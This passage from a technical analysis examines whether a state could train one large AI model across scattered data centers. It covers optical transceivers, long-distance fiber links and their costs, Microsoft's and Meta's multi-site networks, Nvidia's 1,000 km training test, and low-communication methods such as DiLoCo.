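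Existing stocks of signal-processing chips might be enough for one cluster, though. A conventional module usually has one such chip, so 600,000 modules need 600,000 chips, which Chinese makers use in nine days at the rate in the table's first row. A factory with a few weeks of parts could finish the order after imports had stopped, provided that the parts were in China and not in Thailand. Makers that expect US restrictions have a good reason to hold more than that, but how much they hold is uncertain. China could also buy extra parts before it broke the agreement.

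Losing imported parts would therefore delay China substantially only if stocks were small, the government had not prepared, and the cluster needed the newest modules. Huawei could probably keep building networks without imports by using 400 Gbit/s links, domestic lasers and LPO modules, but it would build them more slowly. A shortage of AI chips seems more likely to hold back a large Chinese training run than a shortage of transceivers within the data center.

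China's lead is less clear for links between cities, which need coherent modules to send data over much longer distances. Cignal AI's *Optical Component Revenue Reaches Nearly $25B in 2025* (2026) names two US suppliers, Marvell and Cisco's subsidiary Acacia, as the leaders in 400 Gbit/s pluggable coherent modules.

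## Fiber and coherent optical links between data centers

A pair of optical fibers can carry more than 25 terabits per second over hundreds of kilometers. In the two-site example, with 100,000 H100-equivalents and 1,000 km between the sites, one or two pairs could carry all the gradients. The second premise, that scattered sites lack links fast enough for training, is therefore weak for sites near a country's main fiber routes, but stronger for remote sites and much larger training runs.

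### Many wavelengths on one fiber

A link between cities normally uses a pair of fibers, one for each direction. Each fiber carries dozens of laser beams at slightly different infrared wavelengths. A multiplexer combines the beams at one end, and a similar device separates them at the other. Each wavelength is a separate channel, so an operator can add capacity by plugging in another module at each end, without changing the fiber.

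Most transceivers inside data centers encode data only in the brightness of light. Coherent optics also use its phase (the position of the wave's peaks) and its polarization (the direction in which the wave vibrates). In one common scheme, each symbol, the shortest unit of signal, has one of 16 combinations of brightness and phase, enough to encode four bits. A second signal with perpendicular polarization carries another four bits at the same time. At 60 billion symbols per second each, the two signals together carry 480 Gbit/s, or about 400 Gbit/s after error correction.

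A coherent receiver mixes the incoming light with light from its own laser to recover the phase, and a processing chip reverses much of the distortion. *Comb-Driven Coherent Optical Transmitter for Scalable DWDM Interconnects* (2025) attributes the longer reach of coherent links to more sensitive receivers and better tolerance of distortion. One such distortion is chromatic dispersion, which spreads pulses out because different wavelengths travel at different speeds.

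The band of wavelengths operators use most fits about 64 channels of 400 Gbit/s, or 25.6 Tbit/s per fiber pair. An 800 Gbit/s channel usually takes up twice as much of the band, so faster modules reduce the equipment needed but add little capacity. Adding a neighboring band roughly doubles the total to 51 Tbit/s. In a 2025 demonstration, Toshiba and the Japanese carrier KDDI sent 33.4 Tbit/s over 80 km of fiber, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026).

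Light fades as it travels through glass fiber. About 2.5 percent remains after 80 km, and practically none would be left to detect after 1,000 km. Operators therefore place amplifiers in huts roughly every 80 km. Each amplifier boosts all the wavelengths in a fiber at once without converting them to electrical signals, so operators can often install faster modules at the ends without replacing the amplifiers.

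Every amplifier also adds noise, which limits how many bits a symbol can carry. Shannon's formula gives the maximum for each polarization:

capacity = width of the channel × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

Doubling a route's length roughly doubles the noise, which reduces capacity by about one bit per symbol in each polarization, so the fastest channels have the shortest reach. Long-distance wavelengths have risen from 100 Gbit/s to between 400 and 600 Gbit/s in recent years, and some operators plan 1.2 Tbit/s on shorter runs, according to TeckNexus' *The Invisible Dependency in Your Enterprise AI Plan*.

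### Pluggable modules and line systems

Coherent optics used to require a transponder, a separate unit between the router and the fiber. ZR and ZR+ modules now plug directly into a router's ports, which saves power and rack space. Beyond about 120 km, both ZR+ modules and transponders need a line system of multiplexers, amplifiers and monitoring equipment along the route.

| Equipment | Typical reach | Speed per wavelength | Equipment along the route |
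|---|---|---|---|
| ZR module | Up to about 120 km | 400 or 800 Gbit/s | None, only amplifiers at the ends |
| ZR+ module | Several hundred km, and 1,000 km or more in good conditions | 400 or 800 Gbit/s | Line system |
| Transponder | Thousands of km | 400 to 600 Gbit/s, and up to 1.2 Tbit/s on shorter routes | Line system |

With any of the three, a fiber pair can carry roughly 25 Tbit/s in one band, or less on very long routes. Cloud companies increasingly buy line systems separately from the optics at the ends. IEEE ComSoc reports that Ciena and Nokia make more than 85 percent of these open line systems. A state might therefore have trouble buying new ones after breaking an agreement, but it could still put other suppliers' modules on the open systems it already had.

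The table below converts the bandwidths calculated earlier for the two-site example into equipment, assuming 400 Gbit/s ZR+ modules.

| How the chips exchange gradients | Bandwidth | Wavelengths | Modules | Fiber pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the whole backward pass | 2.7 Tbit/s | 7 | 14 | 1 |
| During the last of four micro-batches | 11 Tbit/s | 28 | 56 | 1 |
| After computing, with a 5 percent slowdown | 36 Tbit/s | 90 | 180 | 2 |

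A 1,000 km route also needs about 12 amplifier huts. If the same 100,000 chips were split among 50 sites in a ring, each of the 50 links would need about as much bandwidth as the single link here, so the 56 modules in the second row would become 2,800. That is still far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of ordinary transceivers in a full network for 100,000 chips.

### Five microseconds per kilometer

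Light travels through glass fiber at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so each kilometer adds 5 microseconds of delay. Microsoft's AI data centers in Atlanta and Wisconsin are roughly 700 miles (1,130 km) apart, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), so a signal between them would take at least 5.6 milliseconds. The actual delay is longer because cables follow roads and railways rather than a straight line. A 1,500 km route would take 7.5 milliseconds.

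Equipment along the way adds little delay. Epoch AI allows 28 microseconds at each site for converting the signal from light to electricity and back, which is the time light takes to travel through 5.6 km of fiber. Hollow-core fiber, in which light travels mostly through air, can cut the fiber delay by about a third. Few routes have it, and sites that exchange gradients only once per step can do without it.

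### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt network

In 2025, Epoch AI worked out how a company could spread one training run over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and a 4,800 km ring of fiber would connect the sites. Together, the sites would draw 10 gigawatts, enough for about 3.7 million Nvidia chips of the GB200 generation. In 100 days at 30 percent of peak speed, the chips would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 100 times as many as in Grok 4's training run.

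The required bandwidth follows from the model and the schedule:

1. The model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion. That makes about 1.8 million steps, so each can take only about 5 seconds if the run is to finish in 100 days.
2. To keep the slowdown to 5 percent even without overlap, the sites must synchronize within 250 milliseconds.
3. At 16 bits per entry, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits (1,150 terabits). By sending data both ways around the ring, the sites can average it with about one gradient's worth of traffic in each direction on every link.
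4. At 6 petabits per second (Pbit/s), the data takes about 190 milliseconds. The signal delay around the ring adds 24, for a total of about 220 milliseconds with rounding.

Each link would need about 120 fiber pairs, with each pair carrying 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s, or 51.2 Tbit/s in total. Fitting 64 typical channels on a pair would take both bands. Using only one band would require laying twice as many fibers, adding about $32 million.

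Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centers. That estimate excludes the coherent modules, which would probably cost several times that amount.

| Item | Epoch AI's figure | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Digging and installation, at $53,000 per km | $256 million | The same |
| Fiber and casing, at $6,700 per km | $32 million | The same |
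| Switches, about 240 per site | $120 million | $240 million |
| Amplifiers | Not in the total; a footnote gives $2.4–4.8 million | $290–580 million |
| Coherent modules | None listed | $1.7–3.5 billion |

A 6 Pbit/s link needs 7,500 channels of 800 Gbit/s, with a module at each end of every channel. The 23 links therefore need 345,000 modules, which would cost $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion at an assumed price of $5,000 to $10,000 each.

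The amplifier estimate also looks too low. With a hut every 80 km and an amplifier for each of 240 fibers, the ring would need 14,400 amplifiers, so the footnote's total works out to only $170 to $330 per amplifier. The estimate of $500 to $1,000 per kilometer makes more sense for a single fiber pair. If so, 120 pairs would cost 120 times as much. The number of switches should probably double, because the calculation gives each switch enough ports for the long-distance links but none for the site's own chips.

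With these corrections, the network costs about 3 to 5 percent as much as the data centers, so Epoch AI's conclusion that bandwidth is cheap compared with the rest of the project still holds. Supply is a bigger obstacle. Dell'Oro Group's *Optical Transport Equipment Market Forecast to Grow 16 Percent in 2026* (2026) forecasts world sales of all long-distance optical equipment at just over $18 billion this year, and the modules alone would equal 10 to 20 percent of that.

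The design also calls for more link capacity than necessary, because it assumes that no gradients move while the chips compute. If the exchange could run throughout the backward pass, which takes about 3.2 seconds, each link would need only about 360 Tbit/s. Seven or eight fiber pairs could carry that, and the network would need about 21,000 modules instead of 345,000. The actual requirement is probably between the two, because micro-batches shorten the time available for overlap.

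Long links add new points of failure, which Epoch AI counts as a disadvantage, but the ring can survive one cut cable. The sites would then form a chain and pass running totals along it from both ends, and each remaining link would carry about as much data as before. A second cut would split the sites into two groups. Random errors matter less, because at a rate of one wrong bit in 10^15, the sites would resend about one packet per step, which takes roughly a millisecond.

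### Microsoft's AI WAN

Microsoft has built the best-documented private network for training across distant sites. A wide area network (WAN) connects places in different cities or countries. Microsoft's AI WAN links its Fairwater data centers to one another and to its older AI supercomputers. The Fairwater site in Atlanta began operating in October 2025. The AI WAN carries no general cloud traffic, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*.

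Microsoft spread out its sites because it could not get enough land and power in one place. The company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* quotes Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, as saying of the need to train across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet." A state with scattered chips would face the same networking problem for a different reason.

Bandwidth falls with distance. In Patel's interview *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, described a one-petabit network between neighboring Fairwater buildings. Lockwood quotes him giving a figure of up to 400 Tbit/s for the AI WAN in May 2025. If a site has 200,000 chips, each with an 800 Gbit/s connection to other racks, those connections total 160 Pbit/s, 400 times the AI WAN figure.

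If all 400 Tbit/s were available between two sites, they could exchange the one-trillion-parameter model's 2-terabyte gradient in 0.04 seconds. That is far more bandwidth than the two-site example needs. But Microsoft says Fairwater can support models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. Exchanging the full gradient of a 200-trillion-parameter model would take 8 seconds, so the sites would have to overlap most of the exchange with computing or reduce the traffic. The 400 Tbit/s may be the capacity of the whole network, in which case any one route has less.

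Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports that the company delivered over 120,000 new fiber miles in the United States in a year. Fiber miles normally count each strand separately, so 10,000 miles of 12-strand cable would account for the total. Microsoft had also acquired some of the fiber years earlier and repurposed it. Epoch AI's ring would contain about 720,000 fiber miles, six times as many.

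Other cloud companies are buying similar equipment. Signal Integrity Journal's *Optical transport market grew to 16 billion in 2025* reports that cloud companies' direct purchases of optical equipment grew about 50 percent in 2025, and that Dell'Oro, a market research firm, expected them to build scale-across links in 2026. *AI demands to drive multiple optical network architectures, Ciena says* (Tomás, 2026) reports that Ciena was shipping systems for such links in volume by June. In the third quarter, suppliers' revenue from large North American cloud companies was 75 percent higher than a year earlier.

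### Routers for long links

Long distances can also overflow a switch's memory. When a switch runs out of room for incoming data, it can signal the sender to pause, but data keeps arriving for one round trip between them. At 1,000 km this takes 10 milliseconds, during which a single 800 Gbit/s port receives a gigabyte. Ordinary data center switches have at most a few hundred megabytes of memory across all their ports.

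Manufacturers now sell equipment with much larger buffers for links between data centers. Broadcom introduced its Jericho4 chip in August 2025 for links of more than 100 km. Cisco followed in October with the 8223, a router with 64 ports at 800 Gbit/s that accepts coherent modules with a reach of up to 1,000 km. Nvidia's Spectrum-XGS instead relies mainly on software that adjusts the flow of data to the distance between sites.

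A state might not need any of these products. Telecom companies have long used routers with large buffers. The traffic of a training run is also predictable, and software can limit each sender to its share of the link so that data rarely piles up. Epoch AI's design uses ordinary switches, though Epoch doesn't calculate how they would handle congestion.

### Time to get a link into service

The time needed to connect two sites depends mainly on what is already between them.

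| Starting point | What is missing | Wait for a commercial buyer | Rough wait for a state that can commandeer equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lit fiber | Nothing, or modules at the ends | Weeks, if the operator has capacity to sell | Days to weeks |
| Dark fiber | Modules, multiplexers and amplifiers | 12 to 18 months, sometimes more | One to three months |
| No fiber | A cable and all of the above | Two to five years for remote sites | Several months to two years |

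The last column is a judgment based on the size of the job, not on any case in which a government has done this.

Lit links between major cities often have high capacity. Microsoft's *Azure networking updates on security, reliability, and high availability* puts the total capacity of the company's WAN, which has over 500,000 miles of fiber, at more than 4 Pbit/s. That total covers many routes around the world, but the 11 Tbit/s in the two-site example is less than 0.3 percent of it. A government could free 11 Tbit/s on a busy route by moving or cutting off civilian traffic.

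It could also add wavelengths to fibers with room for more, since the amplifiers are already in place. Some operators share fibers this way commercially. *Leveraging Digital Twin Technologies* (2026) cautions that research on such sharing has covered only links between two points, not the more complicated networks that connect many data centers. Planning 50 links at once on fibers that belong to different companies could therefore take longer than adding the modules.

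The last few kilometers of a lit route may have the least capacity. A small data center might have a 100 Gbit/s connection to a telecom building that handles hundreds of terabits per second. Upgrading such a short connection takes only ZR modules or even simpler optics, if its cable has unused fibers.

### Dark fiber and the equipment queue

Telecom companies often lay more fiber than they need because digging costs far more than the extra fiber. Installing a kilometer of cable costs over 900 times as much as adding one more fiber pair to it, according to Epoch AI's figures. The spare fibers stay dark until someone installs equipment to light them. Other fibers in the same cable are often in use, so many dark fibers already pass through powered amplifier huts.

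Optical networking equipment is now hard to buy. RETN, an international network operator, published a white paper on the problem on November 9, 2026. Orders that used to take about three months now generally take 12 to 15 months, and some take 18 or more, according to EconoTimes' *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%* (2026). RETN also says 80 to 90 percent of its AI-related requests are for private links, dark fiber or dedicated interconnections.

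RETN sells network capacity, so it has an interest in persuading customers to order early, but market data support its account. Sales of long-distance optical equipment grew by 24 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and Dell'Oro believes they would have grown faster if suppliers had been able to make more. IEEE ComSoc reports that some vendors are quoting delivery dates in 2028. AI data centers compete with telecom companies for chips and other components. CBINEWS's *AI建设潮推高光网络设备价格，交付周期最长拖到18个月* (2026) adds that many operators made their position worse by postponing upgrades they can no longer avoid.

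These waits apply to commercial buyers, and a state could instead take compatible parts from existing networks, as with equipment inside data centers. The 56 modules for an 11 Tbit/s link would fit in a few boxes. The 2,800 modules for 50 sites might be a small fraction of those that a large country's telecom and cloud companies have installed.

Amplifiers take more work to install because technicians have to visit every hut. If the 50 links averaged 200 km, they would need about 100 huts along the way, with two amplifiers in each. Engineers would then set the power of each wavelength and test the links. A few dozen teams could probably do all this within one to three months if the dark fibers were in good condition and ran close to the data centers.

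### New routes

Sites without fiber face much longer delays. RETN says developers building outside established data center hubs now have to involve network operators two to five years before opening, up from one to two. Part of this time goes to arranging power and land, which a state using existing data centers would already have. But operators are reluctant to build a long route for a single remote site, according to CBINEWS. Near cities, developers usually pay for the fiber themselves, and it adds only a few percent to the project's cost.

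Fiber is also scarce. RETN expects shortages until at least 2028 and estimates that average spot prices in 2026 could be 2.8 to more than 5 times as high as in 2025. Faster optics let networks carry more data over the fiber they have, as an executive at the cable maker AFL explains in *AI pushes fiber networks toward a capacity crunch, AFL says* (Tomás, 2026), but they can't connect a building that has no fiber. Dell'Oro also expects networks to keep needing new fiber, according to *Optical advances won't eliminate need for new fiber, says Dell'Oro* (Tomás, 2026).

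A determined state could build overland routes much faster than these commercial timelines. Permits account for much of the time in ordinary projects, and a government could waive them. If one crew lays half a kilometer of cable a day, 40 crews would need 50 working days to lay 1,000 km. Hanging the cable from power lines could be quicker than digging. Other workers would still have to splice the fibers, build equipment huts and bring power to them, so several months seems more realistic.

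Undersea links take longer to build because only a few companies have the ships and factories needed. MViSTA is a 2,500 km cable planned between Malaysia, Vietnam, Singapore and Thailand. Its developers were about to choose a supplier in October 2026 and aimed to start service in late 2028, according to IEEE ComSoc's *MViSTA Subsea Cable Project to Select NEC or ASN* (2026). That is about two years after earlier planning was complete.

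Commercial customers also want more protection against failures than a state in a hurry might insist on. CBINEWS reports that they used to be satisfied with two routes to a distant site but now expect four or more. Separate routes help only if they avoid shared ducts, where one accident could cut them all. A state could start with a single route to each site and, whenever a cable broke, pause the run or continue without the disconnected site.

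The state would not have to connect every site, either. Leaving out a remote site with 500 of its 100,000 chips would reduce its computing power by only 0.5 percent, and it could truck those chips to a site with better links.

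## Training in step across several data centers

Companies have trained frontier models across several data centers since at least 2023 while keeping all the chips in step. In an Nvidia test, two sites 1,000 km apart lost only about 4 percent of their speed. Synchronous training across distant sites therefore works when the links are good enough. How good they must be is harder to establish, because companies disclose little about distances and bandwidths, and the most detailed study relies largely on small experiments and simulations.

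### The known runs

| Run | Distance between sites | Chips | Method between sites | Measured loss from splitting the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra (Google, 2023) | Not disclosed | Several pods of 4,096 TPUs | Data parallelism | Not disclosed |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google, 2025) | Not disclosed | Several pods of 8,960 TPUs | Data parallelism | Not disclosed |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, 2025) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
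| Llama 4 (Meta, 2025) | Up to 3 km | 32,000, later about 100,000 | Data parallelism | Not disclosed |
| Nemotron-4 340B test (Nvidia, 2025) | About 1,000 km | 3,072 | Data parallelism | About 4% |

Google's *Gemini* (2023) describes the earliest of these runs. Google split the model across the TPUs within each pod, a group of chips with its own fast network, and averaged gradients across pods over its network within and between data centers. Google said this network's latency and bandwidth were sufficient for synchronous training but did not compare the run's speed with that of a run at a single site.

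According to Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the chips training that model spent 93.4 percent of the run computing. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives 97 percent for a similar measure in the smaller Gemini 1.0 run. Google attributes all the lost time in the Gemini 2.5 run to failures and recovery from them, so the difference does not show how much the distance between sites slowed training. Any time chips spent waiting during a step for gradients from another site presumably counted as computing. About 4.5 percent of the steps in the Gemini 2.5 run were repeats or rollbacks, so new steps took up only about 89 percent of the run.

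Hardware failures interrupted the Gemini 2.5 run several times an hour. After a failure, Google's software dropped the affected group of chips and continued with the rest at about 97 percent of the run's normal speed. Each failure delayed the run by tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more if the whole run had waited for replacements. A state could handle a broken link or a power cut at one site in much the same way.

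The evidence on OpenAI is much thinner. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, says in an OpenAI video quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* that no single cluster had enough computing power for the model, so "we had to go to multicluster training." The clusters could have been on one campus or in different states, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that the exact distances are not public. OpenAI now trains frontier models both in Abilene and in Microsoft's Fairwater data centers, but it may train separate models at each.

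Meta's Llama 4 run, which is better documented, used the five neighboring data centers that Meta had emptied for the purpose. ZenML's *Scaling AI Network Infrastructure for Large Language Model Training* (2025), a summary of a talk by Meta's engineers, reports that the run began on 32,000 chips and grew to about 100,000. To join the buildings, Meta dug new fiber trenches and quadrupled its network capacity, according to Converge Digest.

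Each building had 76 top-tier switches with 144 links each to the other buildings, or about 10,900 links in all. If each link ran at 400 Gbit/s, a building could send 4.4 Pbit/s, about 400 times the 11 Tbit/s that would be enough in the two-site example with four micro-batches. Llama 4 is therefore good evidence that 100,000 chips in different buildings can stay in step, but not that they can do so over a few fibers.

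Meta's next cluster, Prometheus, will extend the approach to longer distances, possibly more than 100 km. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes links of 16 to 48 Pbit/s between each pair of regions, compared with 6 Pbit/s in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design.

### Nvidia's test across 1,000 km

NVIDIA first trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 chips in a Chicago data center, then used the same number of chips split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. Each site added up its own gradients first, so only one total per step had to cross the link in each direction.

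The software also cut the exchange into small pieces and sent them while the chips were computing. The chips ran at 49 percent of their peak speed, compared with 51 percent at the single site. A round trip between the sites took 21 milliseconds, about twice as long as light needs to travel 1,000 km of fiber each way, so the cable probably took a long detour.

NVIDIA does not state the test's chip type, link speed, batch size or duration. The bandwidth may have been modest. If the chips were H100s and each batch had 10 million tokens, a step would take about 13 seconds. The gradient is 680 gigabytes at 16 bits per entry. Sending it during the backward pass would require about 0.6 Tbit/s, which two 400 Gbit/s wavelengths could supply.

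A frontier run would need a faster link, since 100,000 chips would finish the same batch in 0.4 seconds. The link would have to carry about 20 Tbit/s, or 3.4 Tbit/s with a batch of 60 million tokens. One or two fiber pairs could handle either rate. The test was far below frontier scale. At the speed it achieved, 3,072 H100s would take almost ten months to train Llama 3.1 405B.

Nvidia sells equipment for multi-site training, so it has an interest in a good result, but a loss of 4 percent is plausible because the method puts so little traffic on the link. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) is more pessimistic. It calls staying close to synchronous training over a wide area network "infeasible" and proposes special hardware inside the network to copy and add up updates. Its claim of infeasibility may be true of many sites on slow, shared lines, but as a general claim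 it conflicts with Nvidia's test and with Google's use of synchronous training in several data centers.

### Meta's ScaleAcross study

Li and colleagues studied how different links affect training speed. They report on Meta's production runs, on experiments with up to 128 chips, and on simulations of much larger clusters.

| Evidence | Setup | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Production | About 100,000 chips in several buildings | Stable operation since Llama 4, with no figure for the cost of crossing buildings |
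| Experiment | 64 H100s, dense model with 17 billion parameters | Data parallelism between sites 28% faster than pipeline parallelism at 1:16 |
| Experiment | 128 H100s, 40-billion-parameter model with 128 experts | Pipeline parallelism between sites 49% faster than data parallelism at 1:16 |
| Experiment | 2 or 16 chips, up to 500 km of fiber | Time for most exchanges rises linearly with distance |
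| Simulation | About 100,000 chips, dense model, delay raised from 0.05 to 1 millisecond | Steps 7% longer with data parallelism, 10% longer with pipeline parallelism |
| Simulation | Dense model, same increase in delay, 0.02% of packets lost | Steps 30% longer with data parallelism, 93% longer with pipeline parallelism |

In production, Meta keeps tensor, context and expert parallelism within a zone of a few thousand chips. It uses pipeline parallelism between the zones of a building and data parallelism between buildings. Although the links between buildings are oversubscribed by 1:3 to 1:8, the 11.3 percent of traffic that crosses them causes little congestion. Switches mark fewer than one in 10,000 of these packets with congestion warnings, and 99 percent of the packets arrive within 85 microseconds, compared with 40 microseconds within a building.

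To imitate slower links, Meta's engineers connected two clusters with 48 links and switched off 32, 40 or 44 of them, which gave ratios of 1:4, 1:8 and 1:16. The dense model ran on a separate research cluster, where software limited the bandwidth between two groups of chips as if they were in different buildings. The engineers used the spools of fiber, up to 500 km long, to time individual exchanges, but none of the reported training experiments ran across 500 km of fiber.

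### Which traffic to send between sites

The best method depends on how much data each one sends between the sites in a step:

- Data parallelism sends an amount proportional to the number of parameters.
- Pipeline parallelism sends an amount proportional to tokens per step × model width × number of times each token crosses between sites.

The batch in the dense experiment had 176 texts, split into 44 micro-batches. Data parallelism sent the same amount of data however many micro-batches there were, while pipeline parallelism sent more with each one. The two methods were about equally fast up to a ratio of 1:4, and data parallelism was faster on slower links. When Li and colleagues halved the batch, this difference disappeared, and with still smaller batches pipeline parallelism was faster.

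Pipeline schedules can make the difference much larger. To keep chips busy, engineers often give each stage several separate groups of layers, so each token passes through all the stages several times. Suppose the trillion-parameter model in the two-site example has 130 layers divided among ten stages, five at each site. If each stage handles one layer at a time, every token crosses between the sites 25 times in the forward pass. At 3 TB per crossing, the whole batch sends 75 TB, compared with 2 TB for the gradient. A schedule that runs through the stages from first to last and then from last to first needs only 13 crossings. Li and colleagues tested a schedule of this kind. It was slower on fast links because it required more computing, but faster beyond a ratio of 1:8.

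Adding experts enlarges the gradient but not the activations that pass between pipeline stages, so pipeline parallelism performed relatively better in the experiments as the number of experts rose. It was the faster method for the 40-billion-parameter model once oversubscription exceeded 1:4.

This tendency has exceptions. In one simulation with only two pipeline stages, data parallelism tolerated slow links better than pipeline parallelism, except in the model with 128 experts. Gemini 2.5 is also a mixture-of-experts model, but Google trained it with data parallelism between data centers, presumably because the company had plenty of bandwidth. Splitting the same chips among more buildings hurts pipeline parallelism more than data parallelism, because more pairs of neighboring stages end up in different buildings. A state with two or three large sites could therefore use either method, but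 one with dozens would probably have to rely on data parallelism.

Poor configuration choices can slow training considerably. Li and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the fastest configuration, and in the small experiments it sped up training by as much as 65 percent compared with Meta's production settings. In the simulation of 100,000 chips, where engineers had already chosen data parallelism between buildings, the speedup was only 1 to 8 percent. A state attempting its first multi-site run might lose some time to poor settings even with adequate links.

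The study's oversubscription ratios don't apply directly to a state with scattered chips. At 1:16, each chip with a 400 Gbit/s connection still has 25 Gbit/s to the other site. In the two-site example, 50,000 chips at each site share 11 Tbit/s, a ratio of about 1:1,800. This can work in theory because each site adds up its gradients before sending them, and because the batch is very large. But none of the runs above had so little bandwidth between sites for so many chips.

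Li and colleagues found that adding up gradients first took more memory with the dense model, which forced them to halve the micro-batches. Training was slightly slower on moderately oversubscribed links and 7 percent faster at 1:16 oversubscription.

### Delay and packet loss

Because distance affects small messages most, software can hide much of the delay by sending data in large blocks. If a chip with a 400 Gbit/s connection sends 8 megabytes over 500 km of fiber and waits for the data to arrive before sending more, it uses about 6 percent of its bandwidth. With 2-gigabyte messages, it uses 94 percent. In Meta's fiber tests, though, all-reduces of 2 gigabytes needed manual tuning beyond 100 km.

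Delay alone slowed training only slightly in the simulation of 100,000 chips. With data parallelism, a delay of 1 millisecond, which corresponds to 200 km of fiber, made steps 7 percent longer, for a pooling efficiency of about 93 percent relative to buildings 10 km apart. The slowdown was much larger in another simulation, in which rings of 1,024 chips averaged gradients directly. Each round moved only a small piece of data, and each step required 62 such exchanges, so delay dominated. Nvidia's method avoids long rings between sites, which helps explain how it tolerated a 21-millisecond round trip.

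Delay slows a connection far more when packets are lost. The simulation used the standard recovery method for these networks, Go-Back-N, in which the sender resends the missing packet and everything after it. Over 200 km, the sender is notified of a loss about 2 milliseconds after sending the packet. By then, a 400 Gbit/s connection has sent another 100 megabytes, which it must resend. Over 1,000 km, it would have to resend 500 megabytes. If 0.02 percent of packets are lost and each contains 4 kilobytes, a loss occurs every 20 megabytes on average, so a connection at full speed would spend most of its time resending data.

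Packet loss slows pipeline parallelism more because this method sends data between sites throughout the step, and each late message can leave later stages idle. Over short distances, with a delay of 0.05 milliseconds, even a packet loss rate of 0.2 percent changed the length of a step by no more than a few percent with either method.

Loss rates depend on the network. Meta loses packets more than 20 times as often between regions as within a building, and Li and colleagues cite rates of 0.1 to 10 percent for widely distributed networks. A state that reserved fibers for training could probably lose far fewer packets, since many losses come from congestion. It could also resend only the missing packets, or send redundant data so that the receiver can reconstruct them. *GeoPipe* (2025) goes further than reserving fibers, with an optical network between data centers designed to lose no packets.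 This network and a new pipeline schedule together cut idle time by 79 percent compared with a standard schedule when training two Llama 2 models.

Equipment that works well inside a data center can also perform badly over long distances. Some network cards spread packets over many paths and have to track every packet in transit. One Nvidia card can track 512 packets per connection, or about 2 megabytes. With a delay of 1 millisecond, that limits each connection to 16 Gbit/s. Engineers can work around this limit without new hardware by changing settings to open more connections or use fixed paths.

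### Sites of unequal size and speed

The runs above mostly used similar chips, but a national stock may include several generations from different makers. *Agora* (2026) lists identical accelerators, a fast and known network, and a stable pool of hardware among the basic assumptions of centralized training. Meta found that a single slow chip could slow down an entire cluster.

Differences in size alone between sites are fairly easy to handle. If one site has 80,000 H100s and another has 20,000, engineers can split a 60-million-token batch so that the first gets 48 million tokens and the second gets 12 million. Both finish at the same time, and the final average weights each site's gradient by its token count. Some chips may be left over, because a site can run only whole copies of the model. With Meta's 128-chip copies of Llama 3.1 405B, a site with 500 chips would run three copies and leave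 116 chips, or 23 percent, idle. Larger sites would waste a much smaller share.

The same method works in principle for chips of different speeds. Suppose one site has 50,000 H100s and the other has 50,000 chips a third as fast. If each site receives half the batch, the H100s wait two-thirds of the time, and the pooling efficiency is 50 percent. If the H100s receive three-quarters of the batch, neither site waits. Keeping each copy of the model on one type of chip would avoid mismatches in the constant exchanges within a copy.

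A site's speed can change unexpectedly. ZenML describes a job on 8,000 of Meta's chips in which one data center ran 30 percent slower than it should have. Incorrect network card settings caused about a third of the loss, and monitoring tools competing for processor time caused the rest. The problem appeared only in jobs of at least 8,000 chips, so smaller tests would not have revealed it. With two equal sites and a fixed division of the batch, a slowdown like this reduces the whole run to 70 percent of its normal speed. Shifting work to the healthy site would raise that to 85 percent. Methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo let sites work separately, so a slow site delays the others less, but they give up strict synchronization.

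Mixed hardware also causes software problems. Meta deploys five or six types of hardware a year, and finds that the variety makes jobs hard to move and leaves some chips underused. In slides, Meta (2025) calls training on mixed hardware critical but lists numerics, performance and reliability as concerns. Numerics matter because different chips can round the same calculation differently. These small differences shouldn't spoil an average of gradients, but they make faulty chips harder to find. During the Gemini 2.5 run, Google repeated suspicious steps and compared the results from each chip, a check that requires healthy chips to give identical answers. About 6 percent of the repeated steps involved real hardware errors.

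The speed a large run would lose on mixed chips is uncertain. Li and colleagues varied the number of buildings and the distance between them, but left sites with different chips to future work. They cite a 2024 Tom's Hardware report that China had trained a generative model across several data centers and types of chips, so mixing chips may not be a fundamental obstacle. If engineers could not get the two types of chip in the example to work together, the state could train on the H100s alone and give up a quarter of its computing power.

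## Training methods that communicate rarely

Sites can train one model together while exchanging updates only once every few dozen or few hundred steps. The two sites in the trillion-parameter example would then need a few gigabits per second between them instead of several terabits. The fourth premise, that every training method needs fast links, is therefore false for models of up to about 70 billion parameters. It is probably false for larger ones too, at least when the chips form only a few groups, but nobody has published a test near frontier scale. However, the same amount of computing improves the model less when many sites take part.

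### Local SGD and DiLoCo

In local stochastic gradient descent (local SGD), each site trains its own copy of the model for several steps, and then the sites average their parameters. Averaging after every step gives the same result as ordinary data parallelism.

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of training with infrequent communication to a 1993 paper and notes that researchers have reinvented it several times since. One version, federated learning, lets phones and other devices improve a shared model without sending their data to a central server.

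Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted the idea to language models. The name is short for "distributed low-communication". One round with M sites works as follows:

1. All sites start with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the text for H steps, using the standard optimizer, AdamW. Site m ends up with parameters θₘ.
3. Each site computes the total change in its parameters, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
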